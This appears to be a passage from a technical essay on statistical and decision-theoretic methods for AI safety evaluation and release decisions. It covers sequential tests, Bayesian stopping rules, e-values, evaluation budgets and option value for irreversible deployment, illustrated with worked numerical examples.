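The noise keeps any single holdout record from having much influence on the answers, which is called differential privacy. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of detected discrepancies grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* reports that with ordinary reuse, the number of adaptive questions a set can support grows only in proportion to its size.

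These guarantees cover average scores, which limits their use in safety testing. The experiment used a margin of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by about four percentage points. An error that large might be acceptable for a leaderboard but would hide a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a thousand uses. Thresholdout also gives no protection if the questions themselves leak into the training data.

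### Fewer checks than releases

A laboratory may learn about a version from sources other than its own tests. Suppose each version comes from a separate product team that knows how good it is and wants it released. A central safety office has k releases to allocate and can check only m versions, where m is less than k. The office can ask each team how good its version is, but the teams have a reason to exaggerate.

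*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) solves this problem for k identical places, using a firm filling jobs as the example. Candidates arrive one at a time, report their quality and leave for good if they do not get a place. A check reveals a candidate's quality without error, and the decision-maker commits to the rules in advance.

The office cannot release unchecked versions on the strength of a high report, because every team would then give a high report. Any chance of an unchecked release must therefore be the same for all reports. The office can still use the reports to decide which versions to check. Checking a version and releasing it uses up one release and one check, so in state s, with τ versions left including the current one, the threshold is

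c(s) = V(τ−1, k, m) − V(τ−1, k−1, m−1)

The office checks a version if its reported quality is above c(s) and releases it if the check shows the report was true. A team whose version is below c(s) gains nothing by exaggerating, since a check would reveal the exaggeration. The team can therefore report honestly, and the office does not use a check on its version.

Taori then proves that when releases outnumber checks, the office does equally well by following this threshold rule or by releasing the current version unchecked and saving the check. Any random mixture of the two is just as good. When there are as many checks as releases, only the threshold rule is optimal.

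An example with three versions, two releases and one check confirms this. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1, so an unchecked release is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose the office checks the first version. If it withholds that version, it will release both of the others unchecked, which are worth 1 together on average. If it releases the first version, it has one unchecked release left, worth 0.5. The quality threshold for releasing the first version is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

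- **Check now:** Half the time the first version is above 0.5. It is then worth 0.75 on average, and the later release adds 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The other half of the time the office withholds it and earns 1. The average is 1.125.
- **Save the check:** The first version is worth 0.5 on average. The office then has two versions, one release and one check, which are worth 0.625, as in the earlier table for a single release. The total is again 1.125.

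The office would earn 1.0 with no checks and 1.195 with two. Two checks earn it as much as seeing all three scores without using any checks, because honest reports from the weaker teams make further checks unnecessary.

The two choices are equally good because one release must go to an unchecked version sooner or later, and before a check every version has the same expected value. With k releases and m checks, k − m releases will go to unchecked versions. If μ is the average quality, then

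V(τ, k, m) = (k − m)μ + V(τ − k + m, m, m)

For five versions, two releases and one check, this gives 0.5 + 0.742 = 1.242, compared with 1.0 for no checks and 1.409 for two. The first check adds 0.242 and the second adds 0.167. The threshold should also be higher when checks are scarcer, as Taori proves in general. Here the threshold is 0.695 with one check and 0.579 with two.

The model assumes that the versions' qualities are independent draws from a known distribution and that no release has a negative value, so the office uses every release, even on versions it knows nothing about. The second assumption is a poor one for safety decisions. If each release carries the fixed expected loss of 0.6 used earlier, an unchecked release loses 0.1 on average. With three versions, two releases and one check, releasing the first version unchecked gives a total of about 0.03, while releasing only checked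 versions gives about 0.17. The equivalence is therefore of little use to an office that would not release an untested version.

The most important assumption is that checks are perfect. If a check occasionally misses a false report, a weak team can gain by exaggerating and has nothing to lose. Every team may then claim high quality, and the office can use up its check on a bad version. For three versions, one release and one check, the expected payoff under the same kind of rule falls from 0.695 to at most 0.625, even if the check almost never makes a mistake. A penalty for false reports could make the teams honest again, but in Taori's model the only punishment is losing the place.

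### Paying for each inspection

Sometimes the number of evaluations is flexible, but each one costs money. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Martin Weitzman, 1979) solves a problem of this kind. In the deployment version, a developer has several candidate systems and will release one. It must inspect a candidate before releasing it, and it may return to any candidate it inspected earlier.

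Weitzman's rule gives each candidate an index z, which solves

cost = E[(X − z)+]

X is the candidate's unknown value, and (X − z)+ is the amount by which X exceeds z, or zero if it does not. The index z is the best value found so far at which another inspection is just worth its cost. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is (1 − z)²/2. If an inspection costs 0.02, then (1 − z)² = 0.04 and z = 0.8.

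The developer inspects candidates from highest index to lowest. It stops when the best value found is at least as high as the index of every uninspected candidate, then releases the candidate with that value.

This order can favour a candidate that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a second candidate is worth 1 with a probability of 20% and is otherwise worthless. At the same inspection cost, its index solves 0.2(1 − z) = 0.02, so z = 0.9. The developer should inspect it first because a success ends the search, even though its average value is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the uniform candidate. The gain here is small, as the expected payoff after costs is 0.564 in the recommended order and 0.561 in the reverse order.

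The index of 0.8 applies regardless of how many uniform candidates remain, because the developer can always return to an earlier one. If each candidate became unavailable once the developer passed it over, the threshold would depend on how many were still to come. It would be 0.48 with one more candidate and 0.595 with two, and would approach 0.8 only as the number became large.

The candidates must also be independent. If two versions share training data, a flaw in one is evidence about the other. An inspection can then be worth doing for what it reveals about candidates the developer has not yet inspected, and the index leaves this out.

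The rule can also fail when the number of inspections is capped. If the developer can inspect only one of the two candidates above, the index ranks the long shot first, which earns 0.18 after costs, while the uniform candidate would earn 0.48. The rule still works for identical candidates, because a cap only shortens the list. For different candidates, dynamic programming can solve small problems exactly. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, by Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, proves a guarantee for independent candidates when inspections are free but limited in number. A developer who always inspects the candidate that would most increase the expected value of the best one found earns at least 63% of what the best possible policy would.

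### Spending less within one evaluation

A large evaluation consists of many small measurements, and a laboratory can save resources by making some of them cheaply. For example, it might have an automated grader rate every answer and pay human experts to rate only some of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how often to ask the expert. If the laboratory chooses answers at random, the best rate is

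√[(cheap cost ÷ expert cost) × E ÷ (S − E)]

Suppose an expert rating costs 100 times as much as an automated one, the variance of the expert's ratings is 0.25, and the automated grader's mean squared error is 0.05. The laboratory should have the expert rate 5% of the answers and use those ratings to correct the automated ones. This gives an estimate as precise as one from expert ratings alone, at about 29% of the cost. If the automated grader is too inaccurate, the expert should rate every answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a laboratory can do better still by consulting experts more often on answers where the automated grader is likely to be wrong.

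The laboratory can also save by repeating measurements fewer times. AI models often give different answers to the same question, so evaluators ask each question several times. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that decides during an evaluation when to stop. It tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. It applies two stopping rules, both to individual questions and to whole groups of questions:

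- **Precision:** Stop when the interval is narrow enough. In the validation tests the target was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide.
- **Stabilisation:** Stop when more data has almost ceased to make the interval narrower.

Early stopping is risky when successes are rare, since a single success at building a weapon may matter more than a hundred failures. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

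A simplified calculation shows how much this safeguard can matter. Suppose every success rate is equally likely at the outset and the model fails every attempt. The 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 68 failures, but the safeguard delays stopping until 348. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row and only a 3% chance of failing 348 times. (The tool's own statistical model is more complicated, so its stopping points will differ.)

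Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and 10 repetitions of each. The evaluations ran to the end while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the final scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and by 2.2 points at most.

These savings are large, but the design had many repetitions to cut, and shorter evaluations would save less. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so this test never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch examined separately. In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A laboratory should therefore leave some margin when an interval ends just below a danger threshold.

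### When each attempt is too short

Cutting repetitions affects random error, but an evaluation can also give each attempt too few resources. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that such caps cause evaluations to underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones.

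The institute measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

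The effect of a larger inference budget depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. They rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, and on HealthBench, which tests medical answers. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, a laboratory that finds a budget cap makes no difference on one test cannot assume the cap is harmless on another.

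Tight budgets can also lead evaluators to leave out the hardest tasks. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this for a series of increasingly capable models. Evaluators who used a weighted average of success rates noticed late, or never, that a model had crossed a danger threshold. The delay disappeared when they fitted a curve relating success to task length and extrapolated from it. But the simulation generated its data from the same kind of curve, which favored that method. Real models may follow the curve less closely on untested tasks.

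Stopping an evaluation early can free tokens for longer attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents the tool partly as a response to the growing cost of evaluations with large token budgets. Suppose a laboratory plans 2,000 attempts with a cap of 2.5 million tokens each, or up to 5 billion in total. If 400 attempts give a precise enough estimate, the 4 billion tokens saved would allow 80 attempts with a cap of 50 million. Those attempts could reveal abilities that no number of short ones would. But 80 attempts are too few to rule out rare successes, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time at the higher cap would fail all 80 about 45% of the time.

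## Gathering evidence on one system before a single release

A laboratory with one finished system and one chance to release it must decide after each test whether the evidence is strong enough to stop testing.

The theory of when to stop collecting evidence began with weapons testing. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the US Navy compared two projectile designs during the Second World War by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see which design was better long before the end. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who were advising the government, could not find a rule for stopping early, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

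### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the solution, which he named the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, here that the system is ready and that it is not. The laboratory follows these steps:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable probability of releasing an unready system, and β, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a ready one.
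2. Calculate an upper boundary B = (1 − β)/α and a lower boundary A = β/(1 − α).
3. Start with a running product of 1, and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new result.
4. Release the system if the product reaches B, abandon it if the product falls to A, and otherwise test again.

In the earlier examples, ready systems pass the test 90% of the time and unready ones pass 30% of the time, so a pass multiplies the product by 3 and a failure divides it by 7. If α and β are both 5%, then B is 19 and A is 1/19, or about 0.053. Three initial passes give 27, which is above B, so the laboratory releases the system. Two initial failures give 1/49, which is below A, so it abandons the system. If the system passes, fails and then passes four more times, the product is 3, 0.43, 1.3, 3.9, 11.6 and then 34.7, which is enough for release.

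*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows why the upper boundary limits false releases. Every sequence of results that ends in release is at least B times as probable for a ready system as for an unready one. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that an unready system's chance of release is at most 1/B times a ready system's, and therefore at most 1/B.

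Wald's formulas for A and B are approximate because they assume the product lands exactly on a boundary. In the example, it jumps from 9 to 27, past the boundary of 19. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the formulas guarantee only that the two error rates total at most α + β, so one of them can exceed its limit. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.05, keep each rate within its limit but can require more tests than necessary.

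Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the waste. After two passes the product is 9, and a third pass would take it to 27 when 20 is enough. Their method trades that surplus for a smaller penalty if the third test fails, and the limit on false releases still holds. A failure then lowers the product to 4.3 instead of 1.3, so the system needs two more passes for release instead of three.

### How much stopping early saves

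Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the system is ready. A rule with error rates that low therefore cannot reduce the average for ready systems by taking more observations on unready ones.

A laboratory that fixed the number of tests in advance would need seven to keep both error rates in the example under 5%. It would release the system if the system passed at least five of them.

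| | Five passes out of seven | Wald's test, boundaries 1/19 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Unready systems released | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Ready systems rejected | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Average number of tests, unready system | 7 | 3.7 |
| Average number of tests, ready system | 7 | 4.1 |

The saving depends on the error rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, analysed an idealised case in which evidence arrives continuously. When the two limits are equal, Wald's test reduces the average amount of data by between 36% and 75%. The reduction is 51% at error rates of 5%, 58% at 1% and 64% at 0.1%. Laboratories should not expect a reduction near 75%, because even 74% would require an error rate of about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

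A safety office will usually want a much lower limit on false releases than on false rejections. With limits of 0.1% and 20%, Doerks and colleagues' formulas imply a saving of about 79% if the system is unready but only 35% if it is ready, because the product must move much further to reach the release boundary. They show that the saving in the slower case can fall almost to zero when the two limits are very small and very unequal.

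The optimality result also covers only the two pass rates that the laboratory chose to test. A system that passes 60% of the time fits neither hypothesis well, so its running product may stay between the boundaries for a long time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that such intermediate systems can need more observations on average than a fixed-size test. In the idealised model with both error limits at 0.1%, a system exactly halfway between the hypotheses needs about 25% more data than the fixed-size test.

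### Stopping by belief and payoff

Error rates alone are not enough to decide whether to release a system. Suppose one system in 20 is ready. Using Wald's test in the table, a developer would release 98% of the ready systems and 3.4% of the unready ones, but there are 19 times as many unready ones, so about 40% of the released systems would be unready. The right boundary also depends on how much harm an unready release does and on what a test costs.

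Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, put all of these into one problem. At each stage the decision-maker can stop and act or pay for another observation, and wrong actions have a cost. With a limited number of tests, dynamic programming solves it. Let V(p, k) be the expected payoff under the best policy when the laboratory believes with probability p that the system is ready and has k tests left. Suppose that releasing a ready system gains 1, releasing an unready one loses 9 and each test costs 0.02. Releasing then has an expected payoff of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive when p is above 0.9. The recursion is

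V(p, k) = max{0, 10p − 9, E V(p′, k − 1) − 0.02}

The three terms are the payoffs from abandoning the system, releasing it, and testing again. p′ is the belief after the next result, updated by Bayes' rule, and E is the average over the two possible results, pass and fail. When k is zero, only the first two terms remain.

### Three tests, worked through

The laboratory starts with a belief of 50% and three tests. If one test fails, in any position, then even two passes give odds of only 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, or a belief of 56%, far below 90%. The laboratory should therefore abandon the system after the first failure, without running any remaining tests.

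Only the path with no failures is left to value. The next table shows each point on it.

| Passes so far | Tests left | Belief | Payoff of releasing now | Chance of passing the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | −4.00 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% | −1.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 0 | 84% |
| 3 | 0 | 96.4% | 0.643 | – |

Working backwards from the last row:

- **After two passes:** the third test leads to 0.643 with probability 0.84, so the position is worth 0.84 × 0.643 − 0.02 = 0.52.
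- **After one pass:** the position is worth 0.75 × 0.52 − 0.02 = 0.37.
- **At the start:** the position is worth 0.60 × 0.37 − 0.02 = 0.202.

The laboratory should therefore start testing and release the system only if it passes all three tests. Committing to all three in advance would be worth 0.183, so being able to stop after a failure adds about 0.02.

The same calculation gives the value of other budgets:

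| Tests available | Value at the start | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Abandon the system |
| 1 | 0 | Abandon it without testing |
| 2 | 0 | Abandon it without testing |
| 3 | 0.202 | Release after three straight passes |
| 4 | 0.243 | Release after four straight passes |
| 5 | 0.256 | Release after four passes, allowing one failure unless it comes first |

*Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules* (Novikov, 2008) proves that this kind of backward recursion is optimal under a cap on the number of observations, even when the observations depend on one another. Novikov adds that the laboratory must still compare the result with the value of deciding at once. In the example, the best plan that includes at least one test has a value of −0.02 when the budget is one or two.

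### Why the first tests can be worth nothing

One pass raises the belief to 75% and two raise it to exactly 90%, where releasing has an expected payoff of zero. Neither result makes a release profitable, so one or two tests would be worth nothing even if they were free.

Spreading a budget thinly over many systems can therefore be worth nothing. Suppose the laboratory has six tests and may release any system whose results justify release. Testing three systems twice each is worth nothing, while testing two systems three times each is worth 0.404.

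The laboratory can do better still by using its remaining tests on another system after a failure. With four tests, one release and a second system in reserve, it can switch if the first system fails its first test, since three tests are enough for the second. This raises the value of four tests from 0.243 to 0.324.

The zeros are also misleading when each test is judged separately. A manager who approves a test only if its own value exceeds its cost would never approve the first one, and would lose the 0.202 that three tests are worth together. If the laboratory budgets for three tests and management cancels the third after two passes, the laboratory has spent 0.04 and the system is only at break-even. A laboratory with a small evaluation budget therefore needs to commit to the whole sequence, with the option to stop after bad results.

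The size of this effect depends on the example. At a starting belief of 80%, a single test would be worth 0.16, because one pass would raise the belief to 92%. The first tests are worthless when a wrong release would do great harm, the starting belief is well below break-even, and each test is weak. That combination is plausible for irreversible releases.

### How the boundaries move as tests run out

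After three passes the belief is 96.4%, and releasing the system has an expected payoff of 0.643. The laboratory should release it if no tests are left, but test again if one remains. The fourth test has a 12% chance of failing, which would lower the belief to 79% and the expected payoff of releasing to −1.06. Avoiding that release is worth 0.129 on average and the test costs 0.02, so testing again raises the expected payoff from 0.643 to 0.751.

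The recursion gives a pair of boundaries for each number of tests left.

| Tests left | Abandon if belief is below | Release if belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 99.3% |

The laboratory tests again whenever its belief is between the two boundaries. The zeros above occur because, as the table shows, the starting belief of 50% is below the abandonment boundary with two tests left but well above it with three. As tests run out, the belief required for release falls towards break-even, just as the threshold for a scarce release fell towards the last date. The laboratory also abandons a doubtful system more readily, because it has fewer chances to find out that the doubt was mistaken.

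The boundaries move closer together as the cost per test rises. With one test left, raising the cost from 0.02 to 0.04 moves them from 75.6% and 98.1% to 76.1% and 97.8%. The cost per test matters less here than the number of tests. Having three tests available is worth something until each test costs about 0.12.

If the number of tests is unlimited and each costs the same, the two belief boundaries stay fixed, and the Bayesian rule becomes Wald's test. Dividing the odds at a belief boundary by the starting odds gives the boundary for the running product. For example, a release boundary of 99% corresponds to a product of 99 when the starting belief is 50%, but only about 25 when it is 80%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, explain that their proof of optimality relied on a property of the Bayesian solutions.

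### Testing until something passes

A team under pressure to release may rerun a failed test until it passes. If an unready system has a 0.7 probability of failing each independent try, it passes at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, and in ten tries with probability 0.97.

Suppose the team reports only that the system passed. If the laboratory assumes the system was tested only once, its belief that the system is ready rises from 50% to 75%. But a ready system almost always passes at least once in five tries, and an unready one does so 83% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and the belief should rise only to 55%. If the team instead reports four failures followed by a pass, the odds of readiness fall to 3/7⁴, or a probability of about 0.1%.

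The damage comes from failures missing from the record. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) explains why a Bayesian with the full record can ignore how the team decided to stop. The decision to stop depends only on results the team has already seen. Given those results, stopping is equally probable whether or not the system is ready, so its probability cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

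A laboratory that wants to tolerate some failures can protect itself most simply by fixing the number of tests. If it runs five tests and requires at least four passes, it releases only 3% of unready systems but rejects 8% of ready ones. These figures assume that the pass rates are right and that errors in repeated tests are independent.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

Many evaluators calculate a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. The p-value is the probability of results at least as strong as those observed if the system were unready, and evaluators declare success when it is below 0.05. This limits false positives to 5% if they check once, after a number of tests they chose in advance. The rate can exceed 5% if they check repeatedly and stop at the first success. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone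 who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reach a false positive eventually.

Clinical trials have the same problem, because a monitoring committee looks at the data several times while patients are still joining. Trial designers therefore plan the number of looks and set a stricter standard for each. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries in 1979 that are extremely strict at first and close to the usual standard at the end. An earlier design by Stuart Pocock uses the same standard at every look. For five equally spaced looks, the p-value has to be below these limits:

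| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra data if the trial runs to the end | – | 21% | 3% |

The last row compares each design with a single-look trial that has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only slightly more data than that trial in the worst case, and about 25% less on average when the effect is real. It suits an irreversible release well because it almost rules out releasing on lucky early results. A laboratory can set a looser boundary for abandoning the system, because it can usually reconsider a decision to withhold release.

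The main restriction is that the laboratory must fix the number and spacing of the looks beforehand. A later method by Gordan Lan and David DeMets relaxes this by setting how much of the 5% the laboratory may use by each stage of the trial. The laboratory can then change the timing of its looks, provided the results so far do not influence the change.

### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

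Zhou and colleagues report that people testing AI systems commonly use 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which cases to try and when to stop. Statisticians have developed the e-value for this kind of testing. It is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

A bet is the usual way to explain it. An auditor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the system is unready, at odds that would be fair if it were. The likelihood ratios in the example are bets of this kind. For an unready system, a pass triples the money with probability 0.3 and a failure divides it by 7 with probability 0.7, so the average multiplier is

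0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1

The auditor can't expect to make money if the system is unready. Ville's inequality therefore implies that the probability of the initial $1 ever reaching $1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. If the auditor approves a release only when the $1 has become $20, the chance of ever approving an unready system is at most 5%. In the example it is about 3.5%, even if the auditor never stops betting.

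The auditor may therefore check the evidence after each result, stop for any reason and resume later. The auditor may change the bets, as long as each one depends only on earlier results. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that multiplying successive e-values keeps the guarantee at any stopping time, while multiplying p-values does not. A second team can continue where the first left off without knowing why the first team stopped.

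This freedom means that the laboratory releases fewer ready systems, as the seven-test example shows. A laboratory that waits for a product of 20, but stops after seven tests at most, releases about 91% of ready systems, compared with 97% under the fixed rule of five passes out of seven. However, it needs only 3.9 tests on average when the system is ready. If it removes the cap to release the remaining 9%, each of those systems needs at least nine tests. Testing of an unready system may also continue indefinitely unless the laboratory adds a rule for abandoning it.

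The laboratory needs more data when it doesn't know what pass rate to bet on, or wants to estimate a score instead of choosing between two hypotheses. For normally distributed data, a standard interval that remains valid under continuous monitoring is at best about 55% wider than the ordinary 95% interval. Making it equally narrow takes about 2.4 times as much data. A laboratory should probably use the clinical-trial boundaries if it can commit to a few planned looks at the data, and e-values if it can't predict how the testing will go.

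AI evaluators have begun to use these methods. *CELEUS* (2026) evaluates a language model one example at a time and stops when an interval that is valid at every step becomes narrow enough.

Zhou and colleagues use bets to look for failure modes, which are groups of inputs on which the system scores below a required level. Suppose the required score is 90% and the auditor bets that some group scores only 70%. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and each wrong one by 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the group's true score is 70%, the money reaches $20 after a little over 20 answers on average. The auditor may switch at any point to a group that looks more likely to fail. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

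A search that finds no failure mode doesn't show that the system is robust, so Zhou and colleagues run a second bet, against the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find a failure within a given budget. If the bet against the auditor succeeds, the system passes this particular audit. They prove that passing certifies the system as a whole only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. So an auditor with a weak search strategy can apply the statistics correctly and still certify a dangerous system.

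All these rules also work only if results arrive in time to guide the next decision. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, study online experiments in which a change to a product can affect both whether and when customers buy. Early results can then favour an option that only makes customers buy sooner. A limited pilot of an AI system could mislead in the same way if users' approval arrives within a day and evidence of harm takes three months. Lindon and Kallus construct intervals for what has happened up to any given date, but they advise against treating an early lead as proof of which option is better when conditions change over time.

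## What waiting is worth when a release cannot be undone

So far the laboratory has gathered evidence by spending its budget on tests. Evidence can also arrive while it waits, for example because outside researchers find a flaw or a similar system causes harm elsewhere. A laboratory that makes an irreversible release gives up the chance to act on that later evidence, and the theory of option value provides a way to calculate what that chance is worth.

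### Option value and quasi-option value

Suppose a laboratory believes there is a 0.92 probability that its system is ready. As in the three-test example, the payoff is +1 for releasing a ready system and −9 for releasing an unready one. The laboratory can release now, or it can wait one period and learn for certain whether the system is ready. Waiting reduces the payoff from a ready system to 0.9.

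| Choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 | 0.20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0.92 × 0.9 − 0.08 × 9 | 0.108 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if ready | 0.92 × 0.9 | 0.828 |

Releasing now has a positive expected payoff, but waiting is worth about four times as much.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore. Claude Henry independently reached similar conclusions the same year. Analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages ignore what they would learn by waiting, and so tend to favour developing too soon. Arrow and Fisher called the value this leaves out quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.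 In the example it is 0.828 − 0.108 = 0.72, which equals the expected harm that the information prevents.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe this value as a tax that corrects the analyst's mistake. The naive comparison favors releasing now, at 0.20 against 0.108 for releasing later. Subtracting the tax of 0.72 from the value of releasing now gives −0.52, so waiting is better by the correct margin of 0.628.

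Economists developed a related idea separately in investment theory. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* starts from the observation that firms usually cannot recover what they invest but can often delay investing. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book compares such an investment to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is the extra payoff from being able to postpone, compared with having to choose between investing now and never investing. The laboratory would earn 0.20 if it had to choose between now and never, so its option value in this sense is 0.828 − 0.20 = 0.628.

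Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate corrected this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing without learning anything. For the laboratory, postponing without learning lowers the payoff from 0.20 to 0.108, a loss of 0.092. Subtracting this loss from the quasi-option value of 0.72 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 0.628. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, likewise treats quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait.

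The distinction matters because the net value of waiting can be negative, while quasi-option value cannot. Arrow and Fisher stressed that an irreversible action may be the right one. In the example, the laboratory should release now if its belief is above 98.9%, compared with a break-even belief of 90%.

Waiting also has to teach something. Suppose that the wait exposes an unready system only with probability λ and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 0.108 + 0.72λ, which exceeds 0.20 when λ is above about 13%. A wait with a one-in-five chance of exposing a fault would therefore be worthwhile, but a wait during which nobody is looking for faults would not. (If the developer also repairs faults in the meantime, waiting is worth more.)

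### If the developer can withdraw a bad release

Now suppose the developer would quickly notice an unready release and could withdraw it, reducing the total loss from 9 to 1. Releasing now is worth 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, slightly more than the 0.828 from waiting. The probability of readiness needed to justify releasing immediately falls from 98.9% to 90.9%.

Waiting is better again if withdrawal fails more than about 2% of the time and each failure causes the full loss of 9. A developer who relies on withdrawal therefore needs good evidence that it will work.

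### Harms that show only in use

The main objection to waiting is that some harms appear only after people start using a system. If the laboratory learns nothing by waiting, the relevant comparison is 0.20 against 0.108, and it should release now.

Economists debated this question over land and oil long before they debated it over AI. Fisher and Hanemann call information "independent" if it arrives whether or not development goes ahead, and "dependent" if only development produces it. Arrow and Fisher had assumed the independent kind. An oil company's learning is dependent if it has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that information about environmental harms was usually independent. They accepted that dependent learning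 strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for much of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model AI with independent learning. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should switch when

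current gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss from being stuck includes the future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch, beginning with those where a disaster would do least damage.

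In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because they assume that more capable technology does more damage. These durations depend heavily on the assumptions. For instance, the two technologies start out equally productive, so switching has no benefit at first. By their formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years with the slower growth and 9 with the faster.

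Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm can come to light early only if people use the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering harm early equals first-period adoption as a share of full adoption. This favours faster adoption if regulators can reverse it. Suppose full adoption gains 1 per period if the technology is safe and loses 9 per period if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 15%. Adopting it for a single period has an expected payoff of −0.5. But full adoption in the first period shows whether the technology is harmful, so the regulator can continue only if it is safe. That makes the second period worth 0.85 in expectation, so a regulator who values both periods equally should adopt.

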